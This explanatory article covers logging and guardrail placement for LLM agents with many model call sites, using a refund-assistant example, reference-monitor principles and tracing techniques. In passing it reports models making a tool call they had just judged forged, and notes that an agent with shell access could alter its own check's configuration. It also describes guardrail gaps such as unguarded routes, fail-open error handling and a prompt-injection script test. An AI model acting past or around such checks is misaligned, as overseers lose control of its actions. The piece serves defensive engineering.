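# Observability and guardrail placement in LLM agents that call the model from many places in their code

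## What does it mean to observe and guard an agent?

An LLM agent is a program that calls a large language model (LLM) repeatedly and acts on the answers. Shops use agents to deal with customers, and programmers use them to write and test code. Observing an agent means recording what the program asked the model, what the model returned, and what the program then did. Guarding it means adding checks, called guardrails, that can block what the agent is about to do, change it, or hold it for approval. Both jobs depend on where in the program the calls and actions happen, so we first need names for the parts of an agent.

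### One request, step by step

*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model as a function from a sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) to a probability distribution over the next token, with no side effects and no lasting state. An agent acts on the world only through the program around the model, which engineers call the harness. The harness builds the prompts, sends them to the model and runs the functions specified in the model's output. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness.

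*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) finds no single definition of "harness" in the literature. Some authors use "scaffold" for what exists before the model runs, such as the instructions and tool descriptions, and "harness" for the code that executes it all. The two are hard to separate because a running harness keeps rebuilding that material. The broad sense of "harness" (everything around the model) is also more useful for finding where calls come from.

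An online shop might have a refund assistant with three tools, which are functions the model can ask the harness to run. The `search` tool looks through the shop's help pages, `read_order` fetches an order, and `issue_refund` sends money back through a payment provider. A customer writes that the kettle in order 4471 arrived broken and asks for her money back. The main part of the harness then works as follows.

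1. It assembles a prompt from its standing instructions (the system prompt), the descriptions of the three tools and the customer's message, and sends this to the model. The request and the response to it make up one model call.
2. The response contains a tool call: a short structured text, here in the data format JSON, that names `read_order` and gives 4471 as the argument. At this point the model has only produced text, and nobody has looked up any order.
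3. The harness runs `read_order`, adds the result to the conversation and makes a second model call. This time the response asks for `search`, with the words "broken on arrival".
4. With the help page in the conversation, a third model call yields a request for `issue_refund` and the sum of £38. The harness runs the function and the payment provider moves the money. This is an action, something the agent does that has an effect.
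5. The fourth response is plain text without a tool call. The harness passes it to the customer and stops.

This cycle is the agent loop. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes a design common to several mainstream harnesses and divides the loop into six phases: setting up, building the context, calling the model, deciding between a final answer and a tool call, collecting the tool's result, and checking whether the accumulated text has grown too long. If it has, the refund assistant sends it to a model to be shortened, which is another model call from a different place in the code.

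Engineers call each such place a call site. The assistant has seven of them.

| Call site | When it runs and what it does | Model calls for the kettle |
|---|---|---|
| Router | Before anything else; classifies the message | 1 |
| Fraud-checking sub-agent | After the router reports a refund request; a second agent with its own loop, which reads earlier orders and adds its opinion to the conversation | 2 |
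| Main loop | As described above | 4 |
| Query rewriter | Inside `search`; turns the model's words into a better query | 1 |
| Repair call | When the JSON of a tool call fails to parse; asks a model to correct it | 1 |
| Summariser | When the conversation grows too long; shortens the history | 0 |
| Nightly script | After the shop has closed; grades past conversations | 1 |

If the third response of the main loop lacks a bracket and needs repair, the assistant makes nine model calls before the customer reads her reply, and only four come from the main loop. Coverage is the share of calls or actions that a log records or a guardrail checks, so a developer who logs only the main loop has a coverage of four in nine. The assistant's design is ordinary. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) lists sub-agents, model routing, the compaction of long histories and verification loops among the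 normal contents of a harness.

### Workflows and agents

The word "agent" has many definitions. In *Building effective agents*, a blog note on an Anthropic post of the same name, Willison complained that most people who use the word assume everyone else shares their definition. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) quotes his later definition, that an LLM agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

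Much current usage follows a distinction from Anthropic's *Building effective agents* by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang (December 2024). In a workflow, code written in advance decides when to call the model and what to do next. In an agent, the model directs the process and chooses its own tools. A refund workflow might always read the order, fetch the returns policy, ask the model whether the policy covers the case, and pay or refuse according to the answer. An agent handling the same refund can take different steps on each run, because the model picks the next tool after seeing the last result.

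Many systems combine workflows and agents. The assistant's router is part of a workflow, and Anthropic's examples of routing include separating refund requests from general questions and technical support. The main loop behind the router is an agent.

A developer writing a workflow can list the model calls before the program runs and put a check between two particular steps. Anthropic's diagram of chained prompts includes such a check, labelled "gate". An agent loop has no fixed sequence of steps, because the model may ask for `issue_refund` straight away, twice, or not at all. A guardrail for refunds therefore has to attach to the refund itself, wherever it occurs, and a log has to preserve the order of events because nobody can recover it from the source code.

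### Recording, understanding, preventing

The shop that runs the assistant will want a record of what happened, an explanation when something goes wrong, and a way to stop a bad refund. Achieving one of these does not guarantee the others.

A record needs an entry for every model call and every action, with the time, input and output. Explaining what the agent did also requires links between entries. Suppose the conversation about the kettle grows long, and the customer agrees to take a replacement instead of the money. The summariser drops this agreement when it shortens the history, and the main loop later refunds her as well. The main loop's entries show no mistake, because the refund was a sensible response to the summary the model received. To find the cause, an engineer also needs the entry for the summariser's call and a link between it and the refund. Tracing libraries provide such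 links by joining the entries of one run into a tree, called a trace.

*Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how to run and maintain agents, also treats monitoring as one stage, and detecting anomalies, finding their root cause and repairing them as later ones. It points out that a run can finish without any visible fault and still fail, as when a coding agent finishes building a program that has bugs. The second kettle would not have shown up in an error log either.

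A guard has to stop an action before it takes effect, and how long before depends on the effect. *Kairos* (2026), a design for a monitor at the boundary between an agent and its host system, separates two cases. A system can hold changes to stored data in a separate copy and discard them later, whereas a message or payment to an outside party becomes irreversible as soon as it leaves. The shop can ask for its £38 back, but even an accurate log entry can't prevent the payment if it is written a millisecond afterwards.

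A log can therefore be complete while nothing is guarded. Suppose the shop logs all seven call sites. One entry holds the fraud-checking sub-agent's opinion, "third refund this month, probably fraud". The next holds the main loop's request for `issue_refund`, and the one after that holds the confirmation of payment. The opinion was only more text in the conversation, and no code made the payment depend on it. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports similar behavior in tests of real models. Some models stated that a claim was forged but still made the tool call in the same response, while others did not make the call.

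Sometimes a record is enough. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), a classic tutorial on computer security, calls this compromise recording. For example, an army that knows the enemy has read its plan can draw up another. Computer systems rarely use the approach, according to the tutorial, because discovery can't be guaranteed when a clever attacker can undo the damage and erase the traces. For the refund assistant, a record will probably do for a badly rewritten search query, but it is a poor defense against a customer who has found out how to get refunds for orders she never placed.

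### The reference monitor

The US Air Force already faced the problem of prevention in 1972, when it wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and write their own programs on it. The danger in such a system is a malicious user who is authorized to use it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks each attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The monitor had to meet three requirements.

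- The system must always invoke it. If the check is off for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus, and they too must be tamper-proof and open to full verification.
- It must be tamper-proof, since a check that somebody can alter protects nothing.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

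Anderson showed why the requirements matter using a machine of the time, the Honeywell 635 with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. To read or write a file, however, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran in a privileged state where the hardware suspended the check. The operating system could not itself serve as the reference monitor because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* grants that schemes of this kind generally worked well at isolating running programs. But an attacker would go through the operating system, where the memory check was mostly suspended.

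Saltzer and Schroeder turned the first requirement into a design principle, complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They meant every access, including those during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. They were also wary of programs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. They pictured protection as a wall around each valuable object with a guard at its door, an arrangement in which even an alert guard is of little use if the wall has a gap.

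Both ideas apply to the refund assistant with little change. Suppose a guardrail reads each response of the main loop and rejects refunds above £50. When a response contains JSON that fails to parse, the repair call produces a new version, and the harness runs that one. If the guardrail checked only the broken original, it never checked the version that ran, which may contain a different sum. This is an example of recovery, one of the situations Saltzer and Schroeder named. Or suppose a developer lets the fraud-checking sub-agent call the refund function directly to correct wrongly refused claims. By Anderson's reasoning, the sub-agent, its prompt and its model are then part of the security apparatus, and no one knows how to verify a large language model completely. A check inside the refund function would cover both routes, provided no other code can reach the payment provider.

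Present-day agents tend to fall short on that proviso. Li and colleagues examined several coding agents against the 1972 requirements and conclude that a rule in the prompt satisfies none of them. They conclude that the check has to sit outside the model and cover every path, and that checks in individual tools leave other paths open. *Causality Laundering* (2026) puts its check in a proxy between the model's side and the server that runs the tools, and claims all three properties for it. The paper states that its claim to complete mediation holds under a deployment with no alternative path. Complete mediation therefore depends on the whole installation, and a team that installs the same proxy but leaves a second route to the tools does not have it.

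Resistance to tampering also depends partly on location. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* documentation recommends separating the harness from the sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent works with files and runs commands. Audit logs and human review can then stay outside the container in which the model's commands run. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) describe the opposite arrangement in their own company's product, where the check runs on the same machine as the agent. Signatures reveal any later edit to the log, but Taneja and Weber acknowledge that an agent with command-line access could change the configuration that installs the check, so the log is better protected than the check.

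The quality of a check matters as well as its placement. *Agenra* (2026), which builds a reference monitor for tool calls, acknowledges that a monitor cannot enforce a rule that is missing from its policy. Even if every refund passes through it, a limit of £50 per refund will allow ten £40 refunds for the same kettle. The share of bad refunds that a guardrail stops is the share that pass through it multiplied by the share of those that it catches. If 60% pass through it and it catches 99% of those, it stops about 59% of all bad refunds. This figure assumes that the 60% share stays the same, but someone trying to get money out of the shop has good reason to look for the unguarded route.

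## Why do model calls spread through the code, and what does that break?

The refund assistant, with its seven call sites, resembles agents in actual use. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched the source code of 40 popular open-source agents and found 496 call sites. Each agent had between 1 and 57, with a median of 8.5. Program size is a poor predictor of the number of call sites. Codex, a coding agent, has 894,000 lines of code and two call sites, while STORM, which researches and writes encyclopedia-style articles, has 10,000 lines and 40 call sites. The total of 496 may be slightly low, because searching source code can miss calls whose destination the program determines only at run time.

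### Where the calls come from

Some call sites exist because different teams write different parts of the program. In the shop, the support team might write the main loop, the payments team the fraud-checking sub-agent and the data team the nightly script. Model providers publish libraries that let a program call their models in a few lines, so each team has good reason to install one. Sobolik, in *Efficient multi-provider agent environments with AI gateways*, a guide from the monitoring company Datadog, writes that rules about access, spending, model choice and provider failures then end up in many different repositories. Datadog sells tools for this problem, but the description is plausible. Sobolik adds that one turn of an agent loop can involve classification, retrieval and code generation, and that no single model is the best or cheapest for all of them. The shop might therefore use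 a small model for the router and a larger one, from another provider and with another library, for the main loop.

Developers also add call sites around the loop. *12 Factor Agents* (Dex, 2025), a set of design principles from the company HumanLayer, lists steps a developer may want to add there, such as summarising tool results, asking a model to judge an output, and compacting a long history. Weng and colleagues found many such additions. The coding agent Cline replaces its chat history with a model-written summary. DeerFlow, a research agent, turns model replies into updates to its memory, and the coding agent Gemini CLI can pass a whole task to a remote agent. Gemini CLI also has an optional guardrail that asks a model whether a proposed tool call complies with a security policy, which adds another call site that developers have to log.

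Model calls inside tools are harder to notice. The refund assistant's main loop has a line that runs `search`, but that line doesn't show that `search` asks a model to rewrite the query. Customers won't notice the call either, because they never see the rewritten query. Model output is usually hidden from users in this way. Weng and colleagues split each reply into its separate uses and traced where each one went. Of the 917 outputs they found, 71% went only to the program or to another model. In STORM, one model call fed the next in chains of up to 12 steps.

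### Calls made inside libraries

Third-party libraries can make model calls that the developer never wrote. In *Fuck You, Show Me The Prompt*, Husain (2024) examined what several popular libraries were sending to OpenAI's models. In February 2024 he ran short examples, mostly from the libraries' own documentation, and routed their traffic through a proxy that logged and forwarded each request.

| Library and example | Model calls | What the calls did |
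|---|---|---|
| Guardrails, introductory example | 2 | Asked for a kind of pet and a name as JSON, then asked for a correction because the JSON broke off in the middle |
| Guidance, planning example | 7 | Generated five ideas, compared them, and wrote out a plan for the best one |
| LangChain, SmartLLMChain | 4 | Generated two ideas, criticised both, and wrote a final answer |
| Instructor, validation example | 3 | Produced an answer and had a model check it against a rule |
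| DSPy, quick-start | Hundreds | Tried out examples for use in a prompt and scored the results |

Husain acknowledges that the Guidance example's code clearly shows its five separate requests. A basic Instructor example made a single call, and he saw nothing in it he would have written differently. DSPy made its hundreds of calls while improving a prompt during development, so a user's question would not trigger them, but the run took more than half an hour and he had no warning.

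The Guardrails example is most like the refund assistant's repair call. The library made a second call only because the first response was incomplete. A developer whose tests never produce an incomplete response could use the library for months without learning that it makes this call.

Libraries have changed since 2024, and a newer measurement found no surplus calls. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) compares agent frameworks running GPT-4o on 49 short tasks. LlamaIndex and AutoGen averaged 2.0 model calls and 1.0 tool calls per run, and CrewAI averaged 2.5 and 1.5. Each framework averaged one more model call than tool calls, as a bare agent loop does when each response contains at most one tool call. CrewAI used about four times as many tokens, mostly because it sent a longer prompt with each call.

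These are different frameworks from the ones Husain tested, and in most runs the agent only read one thing and answered. The newer figures therefore can't show that the older libraries have dropped their extra calls, or that CrewAI makes none on a long task. To find out, a developer still has to look at the traffic. Willison's *claude-trace* describes a tool that does this for the coding agent Claude Code. The tool logs each request and response by replacing the functions the agent uses to reach the network.

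### The case for many small calls

Good engineering can produce many call sites. After trying many frameworks and talking to founders who were building agents, Dex reported that most products sold as agents were largely ordinary code with model calls at a few chosen points. *12 Factor Agents* recommends this design.

HumanLayer's deployment assistant is the main example. Ordinary code puts a new version of the company's software on a test system and runs the tests. A model then takes over and generates a request to release the frontend. Ordinary code holds the request and sends it to a person for approval, who replies that the backend should go first. The model turns this reply into a new tool call, which the code also sends for approval. Once both parts are live, ordinary code runs the tests on the production system.

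The model here mainly translates a person's remark into the next step. It can't skip the tests because it doesn't decide whether they run. Dex adds that small agents are easier to test and debug, and that their short prompts make models more reliable. The refund assistant's router has the same advantages. For example, a developer can run it on a thousand old messages and count the wrong labels without issuing any refunds.

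Dex argues from experience and gives no measurements, and part of the argument is about the models of April 2025. Dex wrote then that a loop of more than 10 to 20 turns usually became a mess from which the model could not recover. Dex expected later models to handle longer runs, and advised developers to widen an agent's task only as far as it stays reliable. The advantages for testing do not depend on how long a model can keep running.

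A small model call can have a large effect. Weng and colleagues found that 48% of outputs either influenced which operations the program ran or were run as code. STORM, for example, asks a model whether a user's topic is appropriate and requests the answer "Yes." or a "No" with a reason. The code then checks only whether the reply begins with "No", so if the model writes "no" in lower case or declines to answer, STORM approves the topic. The model's task is narrow, as Dex recommends, but the check fails because of one line of ordinary code after the call. An agent with 40 call sites could have a similar bug at any of them.

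### Logging and policy as cross-cutting concerns

Programmers usually divide a program by function, so the refund assistant has one part for routing, one for searching and one for refunds. Logging doesn't belong in any single part because every part needs it. Kiczales, Lamping and colleagues (1997) describe the general problem in *Aspect-Oriented Programming*. Programming languages let people build large functions out of smaller ones, but some requirements affect many functions at once. The paper says that two properties of a program cross-cut each other if the programmer must compose them differently and yet coordinate them. One of its examples is failure handling, which requires many small changes throughout the system when added to a simple prototype.

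In later work on the idea, Elrad, Aksit and colleagues (2001) use logging as an example, and Hilsdale, Hugunin and colleagues, in *AspectJ*, list tracing and security enforcement among the tasks that cut across a program.

*Basic AOP and AspectJ Concepts*, a short guide for programmers, distinguishes two symptoms, scattering and tangling. Scattering is the spread of similar code over many modules, where each copy can be misused and the copies can become inconsistent. Tangling is the mixing of several concerns in one piece of code, so that changing one can break another. If the refund assistant's developers write the same few lines at all seven call sites to remove card numbers from a prompt and then log it, those lines are scattered. They also leave `search` tangled. This short function used to only search help pages, but now it also contains a prompt for the rewriter, card number removal,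 logging and a retry rule. A programmer who tidies the function and moves the logging up two lines may put card numbers into the log.

Kiczales and colleagues describe a case of tangling in which one part of a system for reading printed text grew from 768 lines to 35,213 after programmers optimised its use of memory and time by hand. Logging is far easier to add than those optimisations, so an agent's code is unlikely to grow 46-fold. But the maintenance problem is similar, because a programmer has to work out which lines serve which purpose before making a small change. Kiczales and colleagues proposed writing each cross-cutting concern once, in a separate program, and having a tool called a weaver combine it with the rest.

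Elrad and colleagues also distinguish two ways a concern can cut across a program. It may add the same behavior everywhere, as when each procedure writes a log entry, or different but matching behavior in different places, as in the two sides of a protocol. Logging a prompt and its response is the first kind, and copying a few lines is enough. Linking a model call to the conversation that caused it is the second kind, because the caller has to pass on an identifier and the function that makes the call has to record it. This is why copied log lines often lack the link.

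### What goes wrong in the refund assistant

Suppose the developers add logging by hand to every model call they see in the code. They find six, but miss the query rewriter because it is inside `search`, which another team wrote. Some weeks later, customers complain that the assistant finds no rule for goods that arrive broken. The log shows that the main loop searched for "broken on arrival" and got back a page about delivery times. It doesn't show that the rewriter changed the query to "arrival" before the search ran, so the developers spend a day trying to fix the search index, which was working correctly.

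A similar mistake happened in gpt-researcher, an agent that writes research reports. An earlier fix added a filter against malicious scripts to two of the functions that display text in the browser, but not to the chat panel's own display function. Weng and colleagues hid a script in one cell of an ordinary table, and it ran in the browser in all five attempts.

Copies of a rule can also become inconsistent. Say the shop lowers its limit for automatic refunds from £50 to £30. The support team changes the main loop the same afternoon, but the payments team, whose sub-agent can also issue refunds, releases its next version two weeks later. Until then, whether a £40 refund is approved automatically depends on which part of the program handles it. Sobolik points out that when policy sits in each team's code, every change to it requires a coordinated release.

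Rules for handling errors diverge in the same way, and this is harder to spot. Five of the six code paths in Gemini CLI's model-based guardrail end in approval, including those for an empty reply, an unreadable reply and a failed request. Two later checks in the same program refuse a tool call when a checker reports an error, but they never take effect because the guardrail has already turned the error into an approval. In 28 of the 40 agents, Weng and colleagues found checks that apply on the main code path but not on others. For instance, SWE-agent limits the model to one action per reply only if the reply uses the standard format for function calls.

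Some calls do appear in the log, but without the customer or task they served. The refund assistant's repair call fixes broken JSON, but the function that makes the call never receives the customer's name, so it can't log the name. After one afternoon, the log may hold forty repaired refund requests that an engineer can match to customers only by comparing times. A guardrail in that function also couldn't enforce a limit of three refunds per customer, because it would have no way to identify the customer.

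A log entry for a shared helper also doesn't identify the task the helper was working on. If the main loop and the fraud-checking sub-agent use the same summariser, its entry doesn't show whose history it shortened. Weng and colleagues counted 579 separate responsibilities at the 496 call sites, because some helpers did different jobs for different callers.

Finally, the assistant will grow beyond seven call sites. The shop starts selling in France, and a programmer adds a model call that translates each reply just before the customer sees it. A guardrail has already searched the English reply for promises the shop can't keep, but nothing checks the French one. The missing check causes no error, and the tests still pass. A new version of a library can also add an unchecked call site without any change to the shop's own code.

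A missing check leaves nothing in the code to find, so Weng and colleagues first had to work out which checks each call site needed. They had a language model describe what each call site was for, without mentioning how the code worked. A separate session of the same model, which never saw the code, derived the necessary checks from this description. They then compared these with the checks in the program, and human reviewers went over the results.

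### How the odds of full coverage fall

Even careful teams miss something when there are enough places to miss. Let *p* be the probability that a team covers a given call site, meaning that it has put the required logging or check there. If the sites are independent, so that success at one is no guide to success at the next, the probability of covering all *n* of them is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *pⁿ*. With *p* = 0.98, this gives

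- 0.98⁷ ≈ 0.87 for the seven sites of the refund assistant, and
- 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36 for an agent with 50 sites.

At 50 sites, the team would miss one on average. To have a 95% chance of missing none, it would need about a 99.9% chance of covering each site.

This assumes omissions are independent, but real ones probably cluster. A team that has never heard of the logging rule will leave logging out everywhere. For the same average *p*, clustering makes an agent more likely to have no gaps, but an agent with gaps will tend to have several.

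Call sites no longer fail independently when they use a shared client, a single piece of the organisation's own code through which every part of the program calls its models. The client contains the logging and the common checks, so all the sites that use it succeed or fail together. If it logs correctly, fifty sites are as safe as one. Sobolik considers such a wrapper sufficient for a small organisation that uses only a few models and has few engineers to spare for a gateway.

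The remaining risk is that some calls bypass the shared client. A programmer in a hurry can still import the provider's library directly, and a third-party library may open its own connection. In Husain's examples, Guidance and DSPy take a model's name and some settings, then make the connection themselves. Guardrails and Instructor take an OpenAI function or client from the developer's code, so the developer could in principle supply the shared client.

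A shared client also applies the same checks to every call, while the call sites need different ones. Weng and colleagues found code that checked something both before and after the call at 82% of sites, but only 26 of the 492 sites they could judge (5.3%) had every check their job required. Programs often checked whether a reply parsed, but less often whether the action it proposed was one of the available options. The researchers reconstructed the list of required checks themselves, and other analysts might have drawn up a shorter one, but it would have to be much shorter to close the gap. Checks on the meaning of a reply depend on what the call is for, so they must either stay at the call site or run in a client that receives the call's purpose along with the prompt.

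## How do tracing libraries record calls from inside the program?

A developer can record each of the refund assistant's model calls by attaching code, called instrumentation, in any of three places: the organisation's own shared client, the framework that runs the agent loop, or the library that sends requests to the model provider. The instrumentation produces a span for each call, which is a record of one operation's start, end and some details.

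### Where the recording code attaches

The shared client can be a single short file.

```
# shop/llm.py, the only file that imports the provider's library
def ask(purpose, prompt):
    with span("chat", purpose=purpose):
        return provider.create(prompt)

# the query rewriter, like every other call site
query = ask("rewrite query", "broken on arrival")
```

The line with `span` opens a record before the call and closes it afterwards, even if the call fails. The purpose of each call is written at its call site, so the record can include it.

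Many agent frameworks run the loop themselves and accept callbacks, which are functions that the framework runs at fixed moments.

```
class Recorder:
    on_model_start(id, prompt):    open_span(id, prompt)
    on_model_end(id, response):    close_span(id, response)
    on_tool_start(id, arguments):  open_span(id, arguments)
    on_tool_end(id, result):       close_span(id, result)

agent = Framework(tools, callbacks=[Recorder()])
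```

The developer writes this once, and it records both tool calls and model calls. In some frameworks a callback can also block the step, so it can act as a guardrail. But a framework runs callbacks only for operations it performs itself. If the query rewriter inside `search` uses the provider's library directly, the recorder produces a span for `search` but not for the model call inside it.

Monkey-patching replaces a library's function while the program is running.

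```
original = provider.create

def recorded_create(prompt):
    with span("chat"):
        return original(prompt)

provider.create = recorded_create
```

Any code that now calls `provider.create` gets the replacement, which opens a span and passes the request to the original. This includes third-party packages whose model calls the developer didn't know about. Monitoring companies offer ready-made instrumentation. According to Sentry's *AI agent observability*, a single set-up call makes Sentry's product start recording for more than ten libraries and frameworks whenever it detects them in the program.

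Patching also works on programs that somebody else wrote. When Claude Code starts, claude-trace loads its patches into Node, which runs Claude Code's JavaScript. In June 2025 Willison used claude-trace to read the description of `dispatch_agent`, the tool Claude Code then used to start sub-agents. Anthropic had not published the prompts.

A patch on the provider's library records model calls but no actions, because the harness runs actions such as `issue_refund` as ordinary functions, without using that library. For this reason, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for monitoring data, encourages developers to write their own spans for tools that automatic instrumentation does not cover.

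*Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes how Google traced requests such as web searches, each of which could involve many programs on thousands of machines. Google instrumented a few libraries that nearly all the programs already used for threads, callbacks and calls between machines, so most teams did not have to change their programs. A few dozen programs out of thousands still needed some manual work, and programs that opened raw network connections did not appear in the traces.

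Dapper worked because Google's programs had those libraries in common. An agent built from third-party packages has fewer such shared libraries. The closest equivalents are the model providers' libraries and the libraries they use for HTTP, the protocol that carries web traffic.

### Why patches stop working

Willison's command-line tool, LLM, had a setting that printed every request to OpenAI's models. The setting used a hook in requests, a popular Python HTTP library. In January 2024 Willison reported that the setting had broken when he upgraded OpenAI's library, because the new version made its calls through HTTPX, another HTTP library, which the hook didn't cover.

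The repair took several attempts. Willison first wrote an HTTPX hook that printed each response. OpenAI's library reads some responses piece by piece as they arrive, but the hook had already read the whole response, so the library had nothing left to read and failed. He next wrapped the stream of pieces, using undocumented parts of HTTPX. This printed unreadable compressed data, so he removed the request header that allows the server to compress its reply. Another developer finally showed him how to log the responses with a documented HTTPX feature.

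The hook that read whole responses broke previously working model calls, and removing the line about compression changed what the program sent to the server. Instrumentation inside a program can always interfere with it in these ways, because it handles the same data as the code it records.

A patch can also miss calls if it runs too late. Suppose the refund assistant's `search` module imports `create` from the provider's library by name. Python then gives the module its own reference to the function. If the patch runs after that import, it changes `provider.create`, but `search` keeps calling the original. The program raises no error, and the query rewriter's calls are missing from the log.

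*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026), a benchmark in which agents work on unfinished research projects, replaces the OpenAI module with a wrapper from the tracing company Langfuse before importing `inspect_ai`, a package for running and evaluating agents. Later sorting the imports alphabetically could undo this arrangement.

Neither of these methods records a raw HTTP call. A programmer can send JSON straight to the provider's web address in a few lines, bypassing OpenAI's module and its wrapper. Willison's later hook is attached to one HTTPX client, so the hook misses requests sent through any other client. A patch on the HTTP library itself catches more of these calls, but it records web traffic, so somebody still has to work out which requests went to a model and which part of the agent sent them.

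| Technique | What the team changes | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared client | Every call site | Calls through the client, with their purpose | Calls that use the provider's library directly |
| Framework callbacks | The agent's set-up | Model calls and tool calls that the framework makes | Model calls that tools and helper functions make themselves |
| Patch on the provider's library | The start-up code | Calls through that library from anywhere in the process | Raw HTTP, other providers' libraries, modules that imported the function too early |
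| Patch on an HTTP library | The start-up code | All requests through that library | Other HTTP libraries and separate programs |

A team can combine these techniques to close gaps, but then a call that passes through both a framework and a patched library may produce two spans. Unless the team removes one, its totals for model calls and tokens will be too high.

### How spans become a trace

An engineer needs links between the spans of a run to explain a mistake. In an example from Sentry, a request succeeds in 4.2 seconds, but the third of its five model calls picks the wrong tool and gets outdated information.

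Tracing libraries link the calls they record using trace context, a small set of identifiers passed along with the work.

1. When the customer's message arrives, the library makes up a random trace ID, say `4b7e`. It opens a first span, `01`, and stores both identifiers as the current context.
2. The main loop opens a span, `07`. The library copies the trace ID from the current context, notes `01` as the parent, and makes `07` the current span.
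3. The harness runs `search` and opens span `0b` in the same way, with `07` as its parent.
4. Inside `search`, the query rewriter makes its model call. The patched provider library opens span `0c` with `0b` as its parent.
5. When the model has answered, the library closes `0c` and makes `0b` the current span again.

The `search` function contains none of this code and has no parameter for the customer's name. The library finds the context in storage that belongs to the current thread or task. The spans of the whole run then form a tree. The labels on the left follow OpenTelemetry's operation names. `list_orders` is the fraud-checking sub-agent's own tool.

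```
invoke_workflow customer_message
├── chat                            router
├── invoke_agent fraud_check
│   ├── chat                        asks for earlier orders
│   ├── execute_tool list_orders
│   └── chat                        gives its opinion
└── invoke_agent refund_assistant
    ├── chat                        asks for read_order
    ├── execute_tool read_order
    ├── chat                        asks for search
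    ├── execute_tool search
    │   └── chat                    query rewriter
    ├── chat                        asks for issue_refund, bracket missing
    ├── chat                        repair call
    ├── execute_tool issue_refund
    └── chat                        reply to the customer
```

The tree has 16 spans, nine of them model calls. If the first span contains the customer's number, an engineer can use the trace ID to match any repair call to a customer, which nobody could do for the forty repaired refund requests. The tree also shows whether the main loop or the fraud-checking sub-agent called a shared helper such as the summariser, because the helper's parent span belongs to its caller.

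However, the tree shows only which operation started which. It doesn't show that the sub-agent's opinion went into the main loop's prompt. An engineer who wants to know whether the opinion influenced the refund has to read the prompts, which the log may not contain.

### How one run becomes several traces

The context is stored in the memory of one process, usually in one thread, and is easily lost when work moves to another. Suppose the harness runs its tools in a thread pool, a group of waiting threads that take jobs from a list, so that two tools can work at once. The pool's threads don't have the context of the thread that handed them the job, so when `search` opens its span there, the library finds no current span and starts a new trace. Some systems copy the context when they create a thread, which can be worse, because the thread may still hold an earlier customer's context when it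 takes a new job. Copying the context with each job prevents both problems.

```
context = current_context()
pool.submit(run_with, context, search, "broken on arrival")
```

A subprocess is a separate program with its own memory, so the harness has to pass the identifiers when starting it, for example in an environment variable. With a message queue, where one program leaves a job for another to collect later, the sender can put the identifiers in the message next to the job. For a remote sub-agent, the harness can send them in an HTTP header. The W3C Trace Context standard defines a header for this purpose called `traceparent`, but it helps only if the receiving program reads it.

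Suppose the shop moves its tools into a thread pool, and the payments team puts the fraud-checking sub-agent on its own server, where it runs its one tool without a pool. If nobody passes the context to the threads and the server, the conversation about the kettle produces five traces. One contains eight spans from the router and the main loop, another contains the sub-agent's four, and the main loop's three tools produce the other three traces. The trace for `issue_refund` is a single span recording that a refund took place. All 16 spans are in the log, so coverage is still complete, but an engineer who starts from the payment can't find the conversation that led to it.

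*Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (Siddharth, Garai and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM system with this problem. Its six agents turn an engineer's request into charts of how computer systems are performing. Five of the agents load a tracing library at startup, and each writes its model calls and tool calls to its own log, so somebody has to join the logs afterwards to follow a request from one agent to the next. The agents already exchange tasks through Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol Google introduced in 2025, and Siddharth and colleagues note that sending the trace context with those tasks would connect the logs directly.

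Joining logs by time is manageable while the system handles one request at a time. When it handles several at once, two entries from the same second may belong to different requests. In this system, the joined log would also be missing the work of the agent that generates schemas (descriptions of how a data source is organised), because that agent isn't among the five with tracing. In the paper's example, a request about computing costs, it does the first piece of work after the orchestrator divides up the task.

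### OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI

Different libraries also need to use the same names for the data in their spans. If one library records the size of a prompt as `prompt_tokens` and another as `tokens_in`, the shop has to translate the names before it can add up its usage. OpenTelemetry publishes naming conventions for model spans in one document and for agent spans in another, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*.

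| Operation name | What the span records | In the refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| `chat`, `generate_content`, `text_completion` | One model call | All nine calls |
| `embeddings` | A request to turn text into numbers, so that a program can compare meanings | Perhaps inside `search` |
| `retrieval` | A search in a collection of documents | Looking up the help page |
| `execute_tool` | One run of a tool | `read_order`, `issue_refund` and the others |
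| `create_agent` | The creation of an agent, usually on a remote service | None |
| `invoke_agent` | One run of an agent | Main loop and fraud-checking sub-agent |
| `invoke_workflow` | One run of a workflow | The handling of the whole message |

An earlier edition of the agent document had no `invoke_workflow`, but it already distinguished agents in the same process, such as those built with LangChain, from agents on a remote service. OpenTelemetry marks spans for same-process agents as `INTERNAL` and spans for remote agents as `CLIENT`, so the main program's span for the fraud check would change from `INTERNAL` to `CLIENT` when the payments team moves the sub-agent to its own server.

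A span's details are called attributes. A span for a model call must include `gen_ai.operation.name` and `gen_ai.provider.name`, as well as the error type if the call failed. It also includes the requested model when that is available. Recommended attributes include the model that answered, the input and output token counts, the temperature, and the reason the model stopped.

Another attribute, `gen_ai.conversation.id`, can connect traces that belong to one conversation. This is useful because each of the customer's messages may start a new trace. Libraries should set the attribute when they have the identifier, for instance because they store the conversation themselves. The refund assistant's harness keeps its own history, so the shop's developers would have to add the identifier.

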